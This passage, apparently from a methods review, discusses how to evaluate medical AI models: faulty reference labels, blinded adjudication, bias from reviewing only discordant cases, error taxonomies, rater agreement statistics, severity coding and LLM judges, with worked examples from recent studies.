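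General models seem to be weaker at reading an ECG tracing than at reasoning about it. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) scored the two abilities separately. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at drawing conclusions from findings, but smaller models with a component for reading raw signals often identified the findings more accurately. No model came close to a physician at reading the signal. Claude did better with a plotted ECG than with the same signal as a list of numbers, so the input format can change the apparent gap between a general model and a specialised one.

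## Checking the reference answer before calling a disagreement an error

When a model's answer differs from the reference standard, either one may be wrong. An angiogram is strong evidence about a blocked artery, but many medical test sets rely on weaker evidence, such as a trainee's reading of a report or a label that software extracted from it. An evaluator who assumes the reference is always right will count the reference's mistakes as model errors, which may penalise one model more than the other.

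### How reference standards fail

Some labels are wrong because of simple mistakes. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate clinical scores from a patient's notes. For the labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values and scripts combined them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. They concluded that at least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or belonged to questions with no computable answer. In one case GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, a script counted one part of a coma score twice.

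Physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Because these were the worst disputes, the original labels are right far more often overall than they were in this sample. On the 887 questions for which Gemini gave a consistent answer, the new labels raised the measured accuracy of four leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Part of that rise may be spurious, since language models can misread a question in the same way and would then match Gemini's label even though it is wrong.

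Other test items have no usable answer. A physician who reviewed common exam questions for *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, found one that depended on an ECG missing from the dataset.

Ambiguous definitions cause a different problem, because two careful people can apply the same label differently. CT-RATE is a public collection of chest CT scans with 18 yes-or-no labels taken from the radiology reports. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 of the reports. It agreed with the existing labels 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), which accounted for about a third of all disagreements. Some of the disputed reports mentioned only small nodes, and the label had no explicit rule for when a node counts as enlarged.

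Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disputes in the other 17 categories and supported GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97. The radiologists also labelled 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch. Against those labels, GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 95.1% and the original labels 93.8%. The gap is small because GPT-5.4's labels and the original ones agree on nearly everything, so looking only at the disputes makes the original labels seem worse than they are. Neither F1 score measures accuracy against the scan, since a label can match a report that is wrong.

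Experts may also disagree about what an image shows. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of three radiologists and several general models with the majority label of five other radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. For an enlarged heart, the three radiologists' F1 was only 0.02 higher than Gemini 3's across all images, but 0.35 higher on those where all five labellers agreed. When the labellers split three to two, another equally good radiologist would be expected to match the majority only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Such cases hide real differences in skill, so the paper recommends reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

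Faulty labels can also favour a specialised model over a general one if only the specialised model learned from the same source, because it may reproduce the labels' mistakes and get credit for them. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a classifier trained on labels from the same public repository. The students' accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. A new panel, which did not see those labels or the classifier's answers, graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The benefit was also not significant when the indeterminate images were counted as all positive or all negative. The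 panel's members often disagreed with each other, so its grades are better seen as a second opinion than as the truth.

### Blinded adjudication

In adjudication, experts review a disagreement and decide whether the model or the reference standard was wrong. Ideally, they work from the original image or record, give their own answer before seeing anyone else's, and do not know which answer came from which source.

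*International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* describes a design close to this. Two radiologists read each X-ray independently, and a third decided the 4.74% of cases on which they disagreed. The readers did not see the AI system's output, earlier reports or the patient's history. Hiding the history removes clues about the expected answer, but some tasks require it. For example, a reader can't decide whether a lesion was an unexpected finding without knowing why the patient had the scan.

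Showing reviewers a proposed answer saves time but may influence them, because a reviewer who is unsure may simply agree. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists saw each X-ray beside labels that a language model had extracted from the report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree".

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, recorded how much this sort of information changes verdicts. Medical experts judged passages from chatbot answers to health questions, then read comments from earlier reviewers or GPT-5 about possible errors, and could revise their judgment. Initially, 22% of their judgments were that the passage had no error. After reading the comments, they changed more than a third of those to an error. Some of the comments must have pointed out real mistakes, but because they described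 supposed errors, they mostly pushed the experts towards finding an error. Recording verdicts before and after the comments lets an evaluator see how large this effect is.

Researchers can also check whether blinding worked. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists guessed whether each diagnosis came from the AI system or a junior colleague. They were right 26.8% of the time, wrong 24.9% of the time and unsure the rest of the time, so they could not tell the sources apart. Blinding is harder when one model writes a paragraph and the other returns a label. Evaluators can reduce both answers to the same form, such as "follow-up required", before reviewers see them.

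The outcome of adjudication is hard to predict. The physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench mostly rejected the original labels. By contrast, in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI output differed from the radiology report in 546 of 650 scans, and the adjudicating radiologist agreed with the original report in all but two.

### Reviewing both models' errors and some agreed answers

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often review only the cases in which one model disagreed with the reference. This favours that model, because correcting the reference can turn some of its errors into right answers, while any wrong answers that match a wrong reference are still marked correct.

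Suppose a yes-or-no test contains ten wrong labels, and models A and B each answer six of those ten questions correctly. Both models are right on three, only A on another three, only B on three more, and neither on the last one. The table shows how many of each model's ten answers are marked as correct.

| Labels that experts check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Only those A disagreed with | 10 | 4 |
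| Those either model disagreed with | 7 | 7 |
| All ten | 6 | 6 |

If reviewers check only the cases where model A disagrees with the reference answer, they correct six labels but miss four wrong ones that match A's answers. A then gets full marks, while model B loses marks for three correct answers. Checking both models' disagreements makes the comparison fair in this example, but both scores are still too high because one wrong label matches both models' answers. Reviewers can find that label only by also checking cases where both models agree with the reference.

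In its guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against correcting only the disputed results. In the FDA's example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A reliable third test, run on the other nine, agrees with the new test on eight. If researchers correct the older test's results for those eight, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%, and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the disease. In fact 51 people have it, and the new test detects 44 of them, or 86%. Both tests were wrong about seven of the people on whom they agreed, missing the disease in six. The FDA adds that even replacing the third test with a coin toss would raise the apparent agreement.

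Cecil and Freedman measured this effect directly. They sent passages flagged by one run of GPT-5 to adjudicators, and 90% of that run's flags counted as correct in the resulting reference. They then ran the same model nine more times with the same prompt. Typically, only 81 or 82% of the new runs' flags counted as correct, depending on which type of adjudicator had set the reference. The new runs scored lower because nobody had checked the passages that only they flagged, so those passages counted as false alarms.

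Published studies handle this problem differently. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, an evaluation in Wales, kept the pathologist's diagnosis wherever the AI system agreed with it and reviewed only the disagreements, without blinding. This review could not reveal a cancer that both had missed. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reviewed 11 selected cases in which the AI system reported a fracture that the radiologist had not. This could only improve the system's record, although the researchers treated the review as exploratory. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* followed a better practice. Its researchers ran a third test on 86 disputed results, which matched the new test in 55, but they left the original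 results unchanged.

A random sample of agreed cases is often enough to estimate how many shared errors remain, and Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended testing at least some of them. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if experts check 100 agreed answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

### Incidental lesions in radiology reports

Many of these problems come up in *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (Park, Ahmed and colleagues, December 2025), a University of Washington study that compared supervised text models with general language models on radiology reports. An incidentaloma is a lesion that a radiologist finds by chance on a scan done for another reason. For each of seven parts of the body, such as the lungs or the liver, a model had to decide whether the report described no incidentaloma, one that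 needed follow-up, or one that didn't.

The supervised models were three encoders, which turn a passage into numbers and assign it to a category. These were BioClinicalModernBERT, ModernBERT and Clinical Longformer, and they were trained on 280 labelled reports. The general models were Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly released weights. Two medical residents labelled the reports, and a radiologist settled any disagreements they could not resolve. The test set had 80 reports with 560 labels in total: 481 "no incidentaloma", 50 "no follow-up" and 29 "follow-up required".

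The main measure was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two incidentaloma classes. The table gives the best result for each model except Clinical Longformer, which the researchers excluded from the detailed analysis because it missed so many lesions that needed follow-up.

| | Macro-F1, two lesion classes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalModernBERT | 0.70 | 0.95 |
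| ModernBERT | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.76 | 0.89 |

GPT-OSS-20b had a higher macro-F1, but the encoders were slightly more accurate overall. Accuracy is a weak measure here because a model that always answered "no incidentaloma" would score 0.86. However, macro-F1 on the lesion classes doesn't directly count correct "no incidentaloma" answers on the other 481, where the encoders did well.

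The model's score of 0.79 and the annotators' 0.76 are not really comparable, though Park and colleagues conclude from their closeness that the best language models perform about as well as human experts. The annotators' score measures how well two residents agreed with each other, ignoring which part of the body a lesion was in. The model's score measures agreement with the final label for each part.

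#### The 33 errors of GPT-OSS-20b

Park and colleagues reviewed all 33 cases in which GPT-OSS-20b disagreed with the annotators. Their error counts and F1 scores are enough to reconstruct the full set of answers:

| Annotators' label | Model: no incidentaloma | Model: no follow-up | Model: follow-up required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incidentaloma | 455 | 13 | 13 |
| No follow-up | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| Follow-up required | 2 | 3 | 24 |

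In three cases the model found the lesion but underestimated its severity. One report described a "tiny sub-6 mm lung nodule, follow-up if high risk". Whether this needs follow-up depends on the patient's risk, so the model's answer was arguably defensible unless the report gave that information.

The review found that the annotators were wrong about all four incidentalomas the model seemed to miss. They had overlooked phrases such as "stable" or "compared to prior exam", which meant that doctors already knew about the lesion. Against the corrected reference, the model missed no incidentalomas, though it still underrated three.

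The other 26 errors were false detections, and most came from disputes over how a lesion related to the reason for the scan. One patient was scanned because of an abnormal chest X-ray, and the report described a small opacity in the left lung. The annotators assumed that this was the known abnormality, while the model treated it as a new finding. The instructions excluded lesions related to the reason for the scan but did not explain how closely related they had to be. A blinded adjudicator might have agreed with the model in some of these cases, but Park and colleagues describe no such review and count all 26 as false detections.

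A second example in the paper does not fit its category of false detection. For a scan done for "restaging" (checking how far a known cancer has spread), the annotators called a lesion incidental and the model did not. That would be a miss, but the paper attributes all four misses to overlooked signs of earlier imaging.

Correcting the four wrong labels would raise GPT-OSS-20b's macro-F1 from 0.785 to 0.804 and its number of right answers from 527 to 531. Correcting only its score would be unfair to the encoders, because Park and colleagues described general patterns in the encoders' mistakes without reporting a similar case-by-case review. An accuracy of 0.95 means that each of the best encoders had 530 to 534 right answers, and the same four corrections could move that total by up to four in either direction. Four labels are therefore enough to change which model is more accurate. The review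 also did not cover the 527 labels that matched the model's answers, and some of those may be wrong.

The paper's significance test, which found the GPT models significantly better than the encoders, has a related weakness. It included only lesions that the annotators had marked as incidentalomas, so it left out all 26 false detections. False detections were the best language model's most common error, and the encoders made fewer of them.

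#### Discordant cases and unequal inputs

Park and colleagues also found 12 lesions that all the GPT-based systems got right and both main encoders got wrong, and five for which the reverse was true. If these were ordinary discordant cases between two models, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference. The counts also leave out every case in which models of the same type disagreed, so the GPT systems could lead by 12 to 5 even though the encoders had slightly higher overall accuracy.

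Most of the 12 reports contained guideline templates that the reporting software had inserted automatically, such as "follow-up per Fleischner Society guidelines". These templates often have no clear link to a particular lesion. Park and colleagues think the encoders relied too heavily on nearby words, whereas the GPT models used "contextual reasoning" to connect each recommendation to the right lesion.

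The experiment cannot establish this, because the two types of model had different inputs. The encoders received the body part, the description of the lesion and at most 100 characters of surrounding text, of which the Fleischner phrase alone would take up 43. The language models received the whole report with every lesion marked, plus written rules for what to exclude. If the reason for the scan or a recommendation at the end of the report fell outside the 100 characters, an encoder could not connect it to the lesion, and even an excellent reader would make mistakes with the same input.

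Other results from the study suggest that inputs matter a great deal. Adding a line that listed the body part for each lesion raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77, almost as much as the 0.09 gap between the best encoder and the best language model. But Llama 3.1-8B had the full report and still did worse than the encoders, so access to the full report was not enough. Park and colleagues chose the 100-character limit after testing on separate reports, so more text may not have helped the encoders much, although that set had only 40 reports. A direct test would give GPT-OSS-20b the same short extracts as the encoders. If its advantage disappeared, the difference in input would be the likely explanation.

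#### The combined system

A final ensemble combined six systems by majority vote: two versions each of GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20b, and the two main encoders. Ties went to the less serious label. The paper reports the ensemble's macro-F1 of 0.90 as an improvement on 0.79, but the 0.90 averages three classes, including the easy "no incidentaloma" class. The ensemble's F1 was 0.988 for that class, 0.889 for "no follow-up" and 0.830 for "follow-up required", so its macro-F1 on the two lesion classes alone was (0.889 + 0.830) / 2 = 0.86.

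The improvement over GPT-OSS-20b is therefore about 0.07, not 0.11. This is still a useful gain, and it suggests that the systems make partly different mistakes. The tie rule may also have helped by removing some false detections, since an incidentaloma was not reported when the six votes split evenly between it and "no incidentaloma".

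## Sorting errors into categories and testing whether raters agree

After adjudicators set aside the cases in which the reference standard was wrong, an evaluator can sort the remaining errors by kind. The resulting percentages depend on the model and on how the evaluator defined the categories, how many labels an error could have, and what the counts were divided by. Changing any of these choices can change which kind of error looks most common.

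### Categories from human diagnostic error

Gordon Schiff and colleagues developed the Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy in the 2000s to classify doctors' mistakes. It records the stage of care at which a diagnosis went wrong, from access and history-taking through tests and assessment to referral and follow-up. Most of these stages don't apply when a model receives a finished case description, because the tests have already been ordered and their results reported. The main stage left is assessment, where errors include failing to consider a diagnosis and giving a finding too much or too little weight.

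Radiologists use a simpler division between perceptual errors, in which the reader doesn't notice an abnormality, and interpretive errors, in which the reader notices it but misjudges what it means. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) adapted this division to the reasoning text that general models produce when they read a scan. It dropped categories that need a patient history, an earlier scan or a conversation between doctors, since the models received a single image.

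Other categories come from psychology, including anchoring (holding on to a first impression) and premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before considering the alternatives). These are harder to apply to models. An investigator can ask a doctor what she was thinking, but a rater who calls a model's error "anchoring" has seen only that a diagnosis appears early in the text and that later sentences support it. Datta and colleagues treat such biases as modifiers of other errors and describe them as observed tendencies rather than established mechanisms.

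### Building a coding scheme

The usual procedure starts with all the wrong answers or a random sample of them. In a step called open coding, two people read some of these answers without fixed categories and write a short note on each, such as "did not mention the normal white-cell count". They then group similar notes and write a rule for what each group includes and excludes. For example, a rule for hallucinated findings might include any finding that the answer describes but the input lacks, and exclude a real nodule reported with the wrong size, which would go under misreading. At least two raters then apply the rules separately, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The evaluator calculates kappa from these independent codes before the raters discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label.

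Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, followed most of these steps. They tested four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Two raters read the reasoning behind all 67 wrong final diagnoses and identified five recurring kinds of error. They practised on a subset, coded the answers with the models' names hidden, and referred unresolved disagreements to a third person. Kappa ranged from 0.824 to 0.939 across the categories.

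Those values are high, but the two raters had devised the categories together from the same errors they went on to code. A harder test is to give the written guidelines to people who had no part in making them. Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Accuracy: Investigating Error Types in GPT-4 Responses to USMLE Questions*, a study of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Two recent medical graduates helped write and revise the guidelines, and a pilot group tried them out. The researchers then recruited 44 people with degrees in medicine or a related field, and had three of them code each of 300 wrong answers. For 109 of the 300, no two of the three chose the same label, even though all three had the written guidelines. Some of this disagreement may reflect the recruits' uneven expertise, since only a little over half had passed a medical licensing exam.

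The choice of agreement statistic can hide a result like this. Because annotators could give several labels, Roy and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either. They counted the labels an annotator left out as well as those chosen, and called the median of 64% "quite high". But if two annotators each choose one of the nine possible labels, and choose different ones, they still agree on the seven that neither chose. Their overlap is then 7/11, or 64%, so a pair who disagreed completely about what was wrong with an answer would match the study's median.

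Some studies report Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa, but it needs similar care. It estimates chance agreement for a yes-or-no category as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters put in the category. In the earlier example of two raters who agreed on 80 of 100 errors but never on a hallucination, kappa was −0.11. Each rater had used that label 10 times, so π = 0.10, chance agreement under AC1 is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.76. The raters therefore seem to agree well by AC1, even though kappa is below chance. For rare categories, it's more informative to report how many errors both raters put in the category and how many only one of them did.

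### Four schemes side by side

In the largest of these exercises, *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven general models 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms, four times each. Two senior gastroenterologists sorted the 928 wrong responses into five groups. They initially disagreed on 77 of them (8%), and kappa was 0.859.

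| Scheme | What the raters coded | Categories | Labels per wrong answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | 300 wrong exam answers from GPT-4 | Sticking with a wrong diagnosis; incorrect or vague conclusion; ignoring that information is missing; non-medical factual error; unsupported medical claim; misunderstanding the task; hallucination; two labels for answers that fit none of these | Several | Median overlap 64% |
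| Yang and colleagues | 928 wrong responses from seven general models | Refusing to answer; knowledge deficiency; ignoring key clues; misinterpreting key clues; inadequate reasoning | One | Kappa 0.859 |
| Datta and colleagues | Reasoning text about 50 difficult scans | Perceptual (under-detection, over-detection, wrong location); interpretive (misinterpretation, premature closure); communication (conclusion contradicts findings) | Several | None reported |
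| Wang and colleagues | 67 wrong diagnoses from four Chinese models | Failing to recognise specific features; incorrect attribution; failing to integrate several organ systems; favouring common diseases; neglecting negative evidence | Several | Kappa 0.824–0.939 per category |

The schemes categorise the same behaviour differently. Suppose a model diagnoses an infection and overlooks a normal test result that makes one unlikely. Yang and colleagues would probably classify this as ignored clues, and Wang and colleagues as neglected negative evidence. Under the exam scheme it would probably be an incorrect conclusion, whose definition includes relying on only a few symptoms. Comparing percentages across these studies therefore can't show that one model ignores evidence more often than another.

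Some categories also depend on the model's instructions. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 identified two abnormal joins between foot bones but named only one in its diagnosis, probably because the prompt asked for a single, specific answer. Datta and colleagues also attribute the omission to the question's framing. Their examples are useful for training raters, but without counts for each category, their remark that perceptual errors were prevalent is hard to assess.

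The exam scheme is the oldest and concerns a model from 2023, but one of its labels is still worth copying. Annotators could mark a wrong answer as a "reasonable response", and they did so for 29% of the answers to which at least two of them gave the same label. Without this option, raters have to find a fault in every answer that differs from the reference standard, even when the reference is debatable.

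A comparison can also be misleading if different people apply the same scheme. Yang and colleagues had five of the participating physicians classify their own mistakes, and 64% were put down to knowledge deficiency, compared with 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. They conclude that advanced models could make up for gaps in doctors' knowledge. They may be right, but a physician knows whether she had heard of a disease, whereas a rater has to guess from a model's text whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. The models also listed about five possible diagnoses per case and the physicians 1.4, so the models' answers contained more evidence of knowledge. The comparison would be fairer if the same raters classified written answers from both without knowing who wrote them.

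### Categories that also apply to a classifier

All four schemes assume a written answer, so an evaluator can apply only some of their categories to a task-specific classifier.

| Category | Can an evaluator code it for a classifier? |
|---|---|
| Under-detection | Yes, as a false negative, if the finding is on the classifier's list |
| Over-detection | Yes, as a false positive, but an invented finding and a misread one look the same |
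| Wrong location | Only if the output marks a region of the image |
| Misinterpreted finding | Only if it scores findings and diagnoses separately |
| Conclusion contradicts findings | Only if it has several outputs, such as high scores for both "normal" and "pneumonia" |
| Refusing to answer | Yes, if it can reject an image |
| Knowledge deficiency | No; the nearest equivalent is a disease missing from its list |
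| Premature closure, anchoring, neglected negative evidence | No; the output contains no reasoning to code |

One of Datta and colleagues' cases illustrates the overlap. The scan showed a ureterocele, a ballooning at the bladder end of the tube that drains the kidney. GPT-5 missed it, described multiple cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. A classifier with "ureterocele" and "kidney cysts" on its list could make the same two mistakes, and an evaluator could count them the same way.

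A sensible report would therefore compare the two systems on missed and falsely reported conditions, and give the remaining categories separately for the language model. By contrast, Wang and colleagues could code a medical language-model tool, Leftdoctor GPT, the same way as their three general models.

### Labels, denominators and the order of errors

Suppose a model gives wrong follow-up advice for ten patients with lung nodules, and raters agree perfectly about every fault in its answers.

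| Answers | Faults, in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Misreads the nodule's size, then applies an outdated guideline |
| 5 to 7 | Leaves out three relevant features: smoking history, irregular edge and position in the upper lobe |
| 8 to 10 | Describes the nodule correctly, then applies an outdated guideline |

Three reasonable ways of counting give three different leading categories:

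| Counting rule | Misreading | Omission | Guideline error | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault in each answer | 4 | 3 | 3 | Misreading |
| Every fault | 4 | 9 | 7 | Omission |
| Answers with at least one such fault | 4 | 3 | 7 | Guideline error |

Each of these counts is correct. A developer deciding what to fix might prefer the third count, because seven of the ten answers contain a guideline error, though correcting that error alone would be certain to repair only answers 8 to 10. The second count gives a lot of weight to three bad answers, and would give them even more if the raters split "irregular edge" into two features.

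Coding only the first fault makes sense if early mistakes tend to produce later ones. Roy and colleagues found some support for this. When "sticking with the wrong diagnosis" occurred alongside other errors, it came before them 60% of the time and after them 26% of the time. They suggest that GPT-4 committed to an answer and then invented or ignored facts to support it. However, their definition of this error requires the model to state its wrong answer early in the response, so this error would tend to come first anyway.

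Allowing several labels makes the denominator more important. Of the 55 wrong diagnoses of relapsing polychondritis in the study by Wang and colleagues, six received two labels, for a total of 61. The tables imply that five of the six came from one general model, DeepSeek-V3, which made only eight errors. Comparing it with Leftdoctor GPT on neglected negative evidence gives a different impression with each denominator:

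| Neglected negative evidence | DeepSeek-V3 | Leftdoctor GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all error labels | 5 of 13 (38%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Share of wrong diagnoses | 5 of 8 (63%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Share of all cases | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |

This error made up a larger share of the general model's wrong diagnoses, but across all cases the general model made it half as often as the medical tool. The rate across all cases, shown in the last row, is what matters to a patient, because it estimates how often someone with this disease would encounter this error. With so few errors, though, neither model's profile is at all certain.

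Better models are especially likely to look worse when each kind of mistake is reported as a share of errors rather than of all responses. In the study of digestive symptoms, ignored clues accounted for 56% of GPT-3.5's errors and 73% of GPT-4o's. But GPT-3.5 made 207 errors in 268 responses and GPT-4o made 96, so GPT-3.5 ignored key clues in about 43% of all its responses, compared with 26% for GPT-4o. Ignored clues made up a larger share of GPT-4o's errors because its other errors fell even more.

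Repeated runs on the same cases can distort error profiles as well as significance tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 64 errors over four rounds of the same 67 cases, with 19 in its worst round, so all 64 could have come from as few as 19 cases. Reporting the number of distinct cases in each error category would show whether a pattern occurs across many patients or only a few difficult ones.

### Severity as a second axis

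Errors of the same kind can differ widely in potential harm. Leaving a harmless cyst out of a report and leaving out a tumour are both omissions. Raters therefore need to code each error's severity separately from its kind.

Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*. The models answered simulated patients' questions about preparing for a colonoscopy, which involved no diagnosis, but the method would carry over to diagnostic errors. The researchers called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly lead to poor bowel preparation, a breach of the rules on medication or fasting, or a cancelled procedure. Human raters coded 50 conversations from each of four general models.

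| | Errors | Harmful errors | Harmful share of errors | Answers with a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 114 | 37 | 32% | 33 of 251 (13.1%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 30 | 52% | 30 of 237 (12.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 9 of 250 (3.6%) |
| o3 | 17 | 11 | 65% | 10 of 231 (4.3%) |

Of the four models, OpenAI's o3 had the highest percentage of errors that were harmful, and Mistral Large had the lowest. But Mistral Large made the largest number of harmful errors, more than three times as many as o3. The count is a better guide to risk, because Mistral Large's low percentage mostly reflects its 77 harmless mistakes, and making more harmless mistakes doesn't make a model safer. The high percentage for o3 is still useful to someone checking its answers, because an error from o3 is more likely to matter. That percentage is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval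 of about 41% to 83% if the 17 errors are treated as independent.

Counting only harmful errors also removes o3's lead over GPT-4.1. Although o3 made 11 fewer errors in total, the two models made the same number of harmful errors, and a slightly higher proportion of o3's answers contained one. That difference is far too small to rank the models.

A yes-or-no rating is fairly crude, because under this definition a cancelled appointment counts the same as a dangerous change to diabetes medication. A diagnostic study would probably need several levels of severity, perhaps separating errors that would delay urgent treatment from those that would lead to an unnecessary test. Agreement on severity also needs to be measured separately. Kaumenova and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.74 among the expert and experienced raters, but this measures agreement on whether an answer was correct, not on the type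 of error or its harm.

### Language models as error coders

Classifying errors by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's answers. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used one in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, which tested 95 language models on 87 clinical text tasks. They used the judge to check the models' step-by-step reasoning for hallucination, omission and incompleteness, and clinicians reviewed its output.

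If clinicians review only the errors that the judge flags, they can measure its precision but not its recall, the share of all real errors that it flags. Suppose the judge flags 100 errors and clinicians confirm 95. Its precision is 95%, but its recall would be 86% if the answers contained 110 real errors and 24% if they contained 400. To estimate recall, clinicians also need to code a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

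Kaumenova and colleagues compared four LLM judges with expert raters on 252 answers and chose DeepSeek-R1, which had a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.58. The published figures imply that the experts found 40 faulty answers. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 41 answers, including 23 of those 40, and missed the other 17. It agreed with the experts on 86% of all answers, only slightly more than the 84% agreement that a judge would get by never flagging anything.

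Llama 3.3's published precision (0.63) and recall (0.40) are consistent with its accuracy only if the two values were swapped. In that case, it found 25 of the 40 errors, more than any other judge, but also raised many more false alarms.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's apparent false alarms were real errors that the experts had let pass. In one, a model had described Tylenol as an anti-inflammatory drug, which is incorrect but harmless in this setting. The judge's precision is therefore somewhat better than 0.56 suggests. Its recall is harder to excuse, and it also varied with the model under review. The researchers tested a safety filter that replaced every answer DeepSeek-R1 judged wrong with advice to contact a clinician, and the before-and-after counts show how many faulty answers it caught:

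| | Faulty answers caught | Answers with a harmful error caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 53 of 80 (66%) | 22 of 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 of 52 (44%) | 12 of 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 of 23 (35%) | 1 of 9 |
| o3 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 10 |

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, caught a smaller share of the errors made by better models, probably because those models make subtler mistakes, though the counts for GPT-4.1 and o3 are small. For error analysis, this is worse than uniformly low recall because it distorts comparisons between models. Human raters found harmful errors in about three times as many answers from Mistral Large as from o3. Counting only the errors that DeepSeek-R1 caught would have made the ratio 22 to 1.

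#### LiveMedBench's seven root causes

Assigning a cause to an error is harder than spotting one. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 for both. The benchmark contains 2,756 cases from online medical forums. For each case, a small language model turned a physician's reply into a list of criteria, and GPT-4.1 marked other models' answers against it. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, at 39.2%. GPT-4.1 then reviewed the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models and sorted the failures into seven root causes.

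The most common error type was "contextual neglect and integration failure", at 35 to 48% depending on the model, followed by overgeneralised or rigid use of guidelines, at 22 to 32%. Hallucinations and knowledge gaps each accounted for about 0 to 8%. Yan and colleagues conclude that leading models have the medical facts they need but struggle to apply them to a particular patient.

The root causes GPT-4.1 assigned should be treated with caution. Two physicians checked the criteria and GPT-4.1's marking on 50 cases, but not the root causes. The marking agreed reasonably well with the physicians' (macro-F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.89 between the two physicians), but this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can identify why an answer failed. It also scored only 13.8% on the benchmark itself, well below the best models it was diagnosing, although explaining an error may be easier than avoiding it.

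The two leading categories also overlap. One covers answers that ignore a patient's details, including reasons to avoid a treatment, and the other covers answers that apply guidelines without adapting them to the case. An answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease fits both. Without a measure of agreement, we can't know whether a second coder would sort such answers similarly or would put some of them under missing knowledge.

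The lowest-scoring cases aren't typical errors either, and some may not be errors at all. Yan and colleagues compared each model's worst 100 cases with those of the others and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.24, which means that two sets share about 39 cases. Two random draws of 100 from the 2,756 cases would share about four. Yan and colleagues call the overlap low and take it as evidence that the failures reflect individual models' weaknesses and not faulty data. But the shared cases could be unusually hard, or they could be cases in which the physician's forum reply was incomplete or idiosyncratic and every model lost marks for departing from it.

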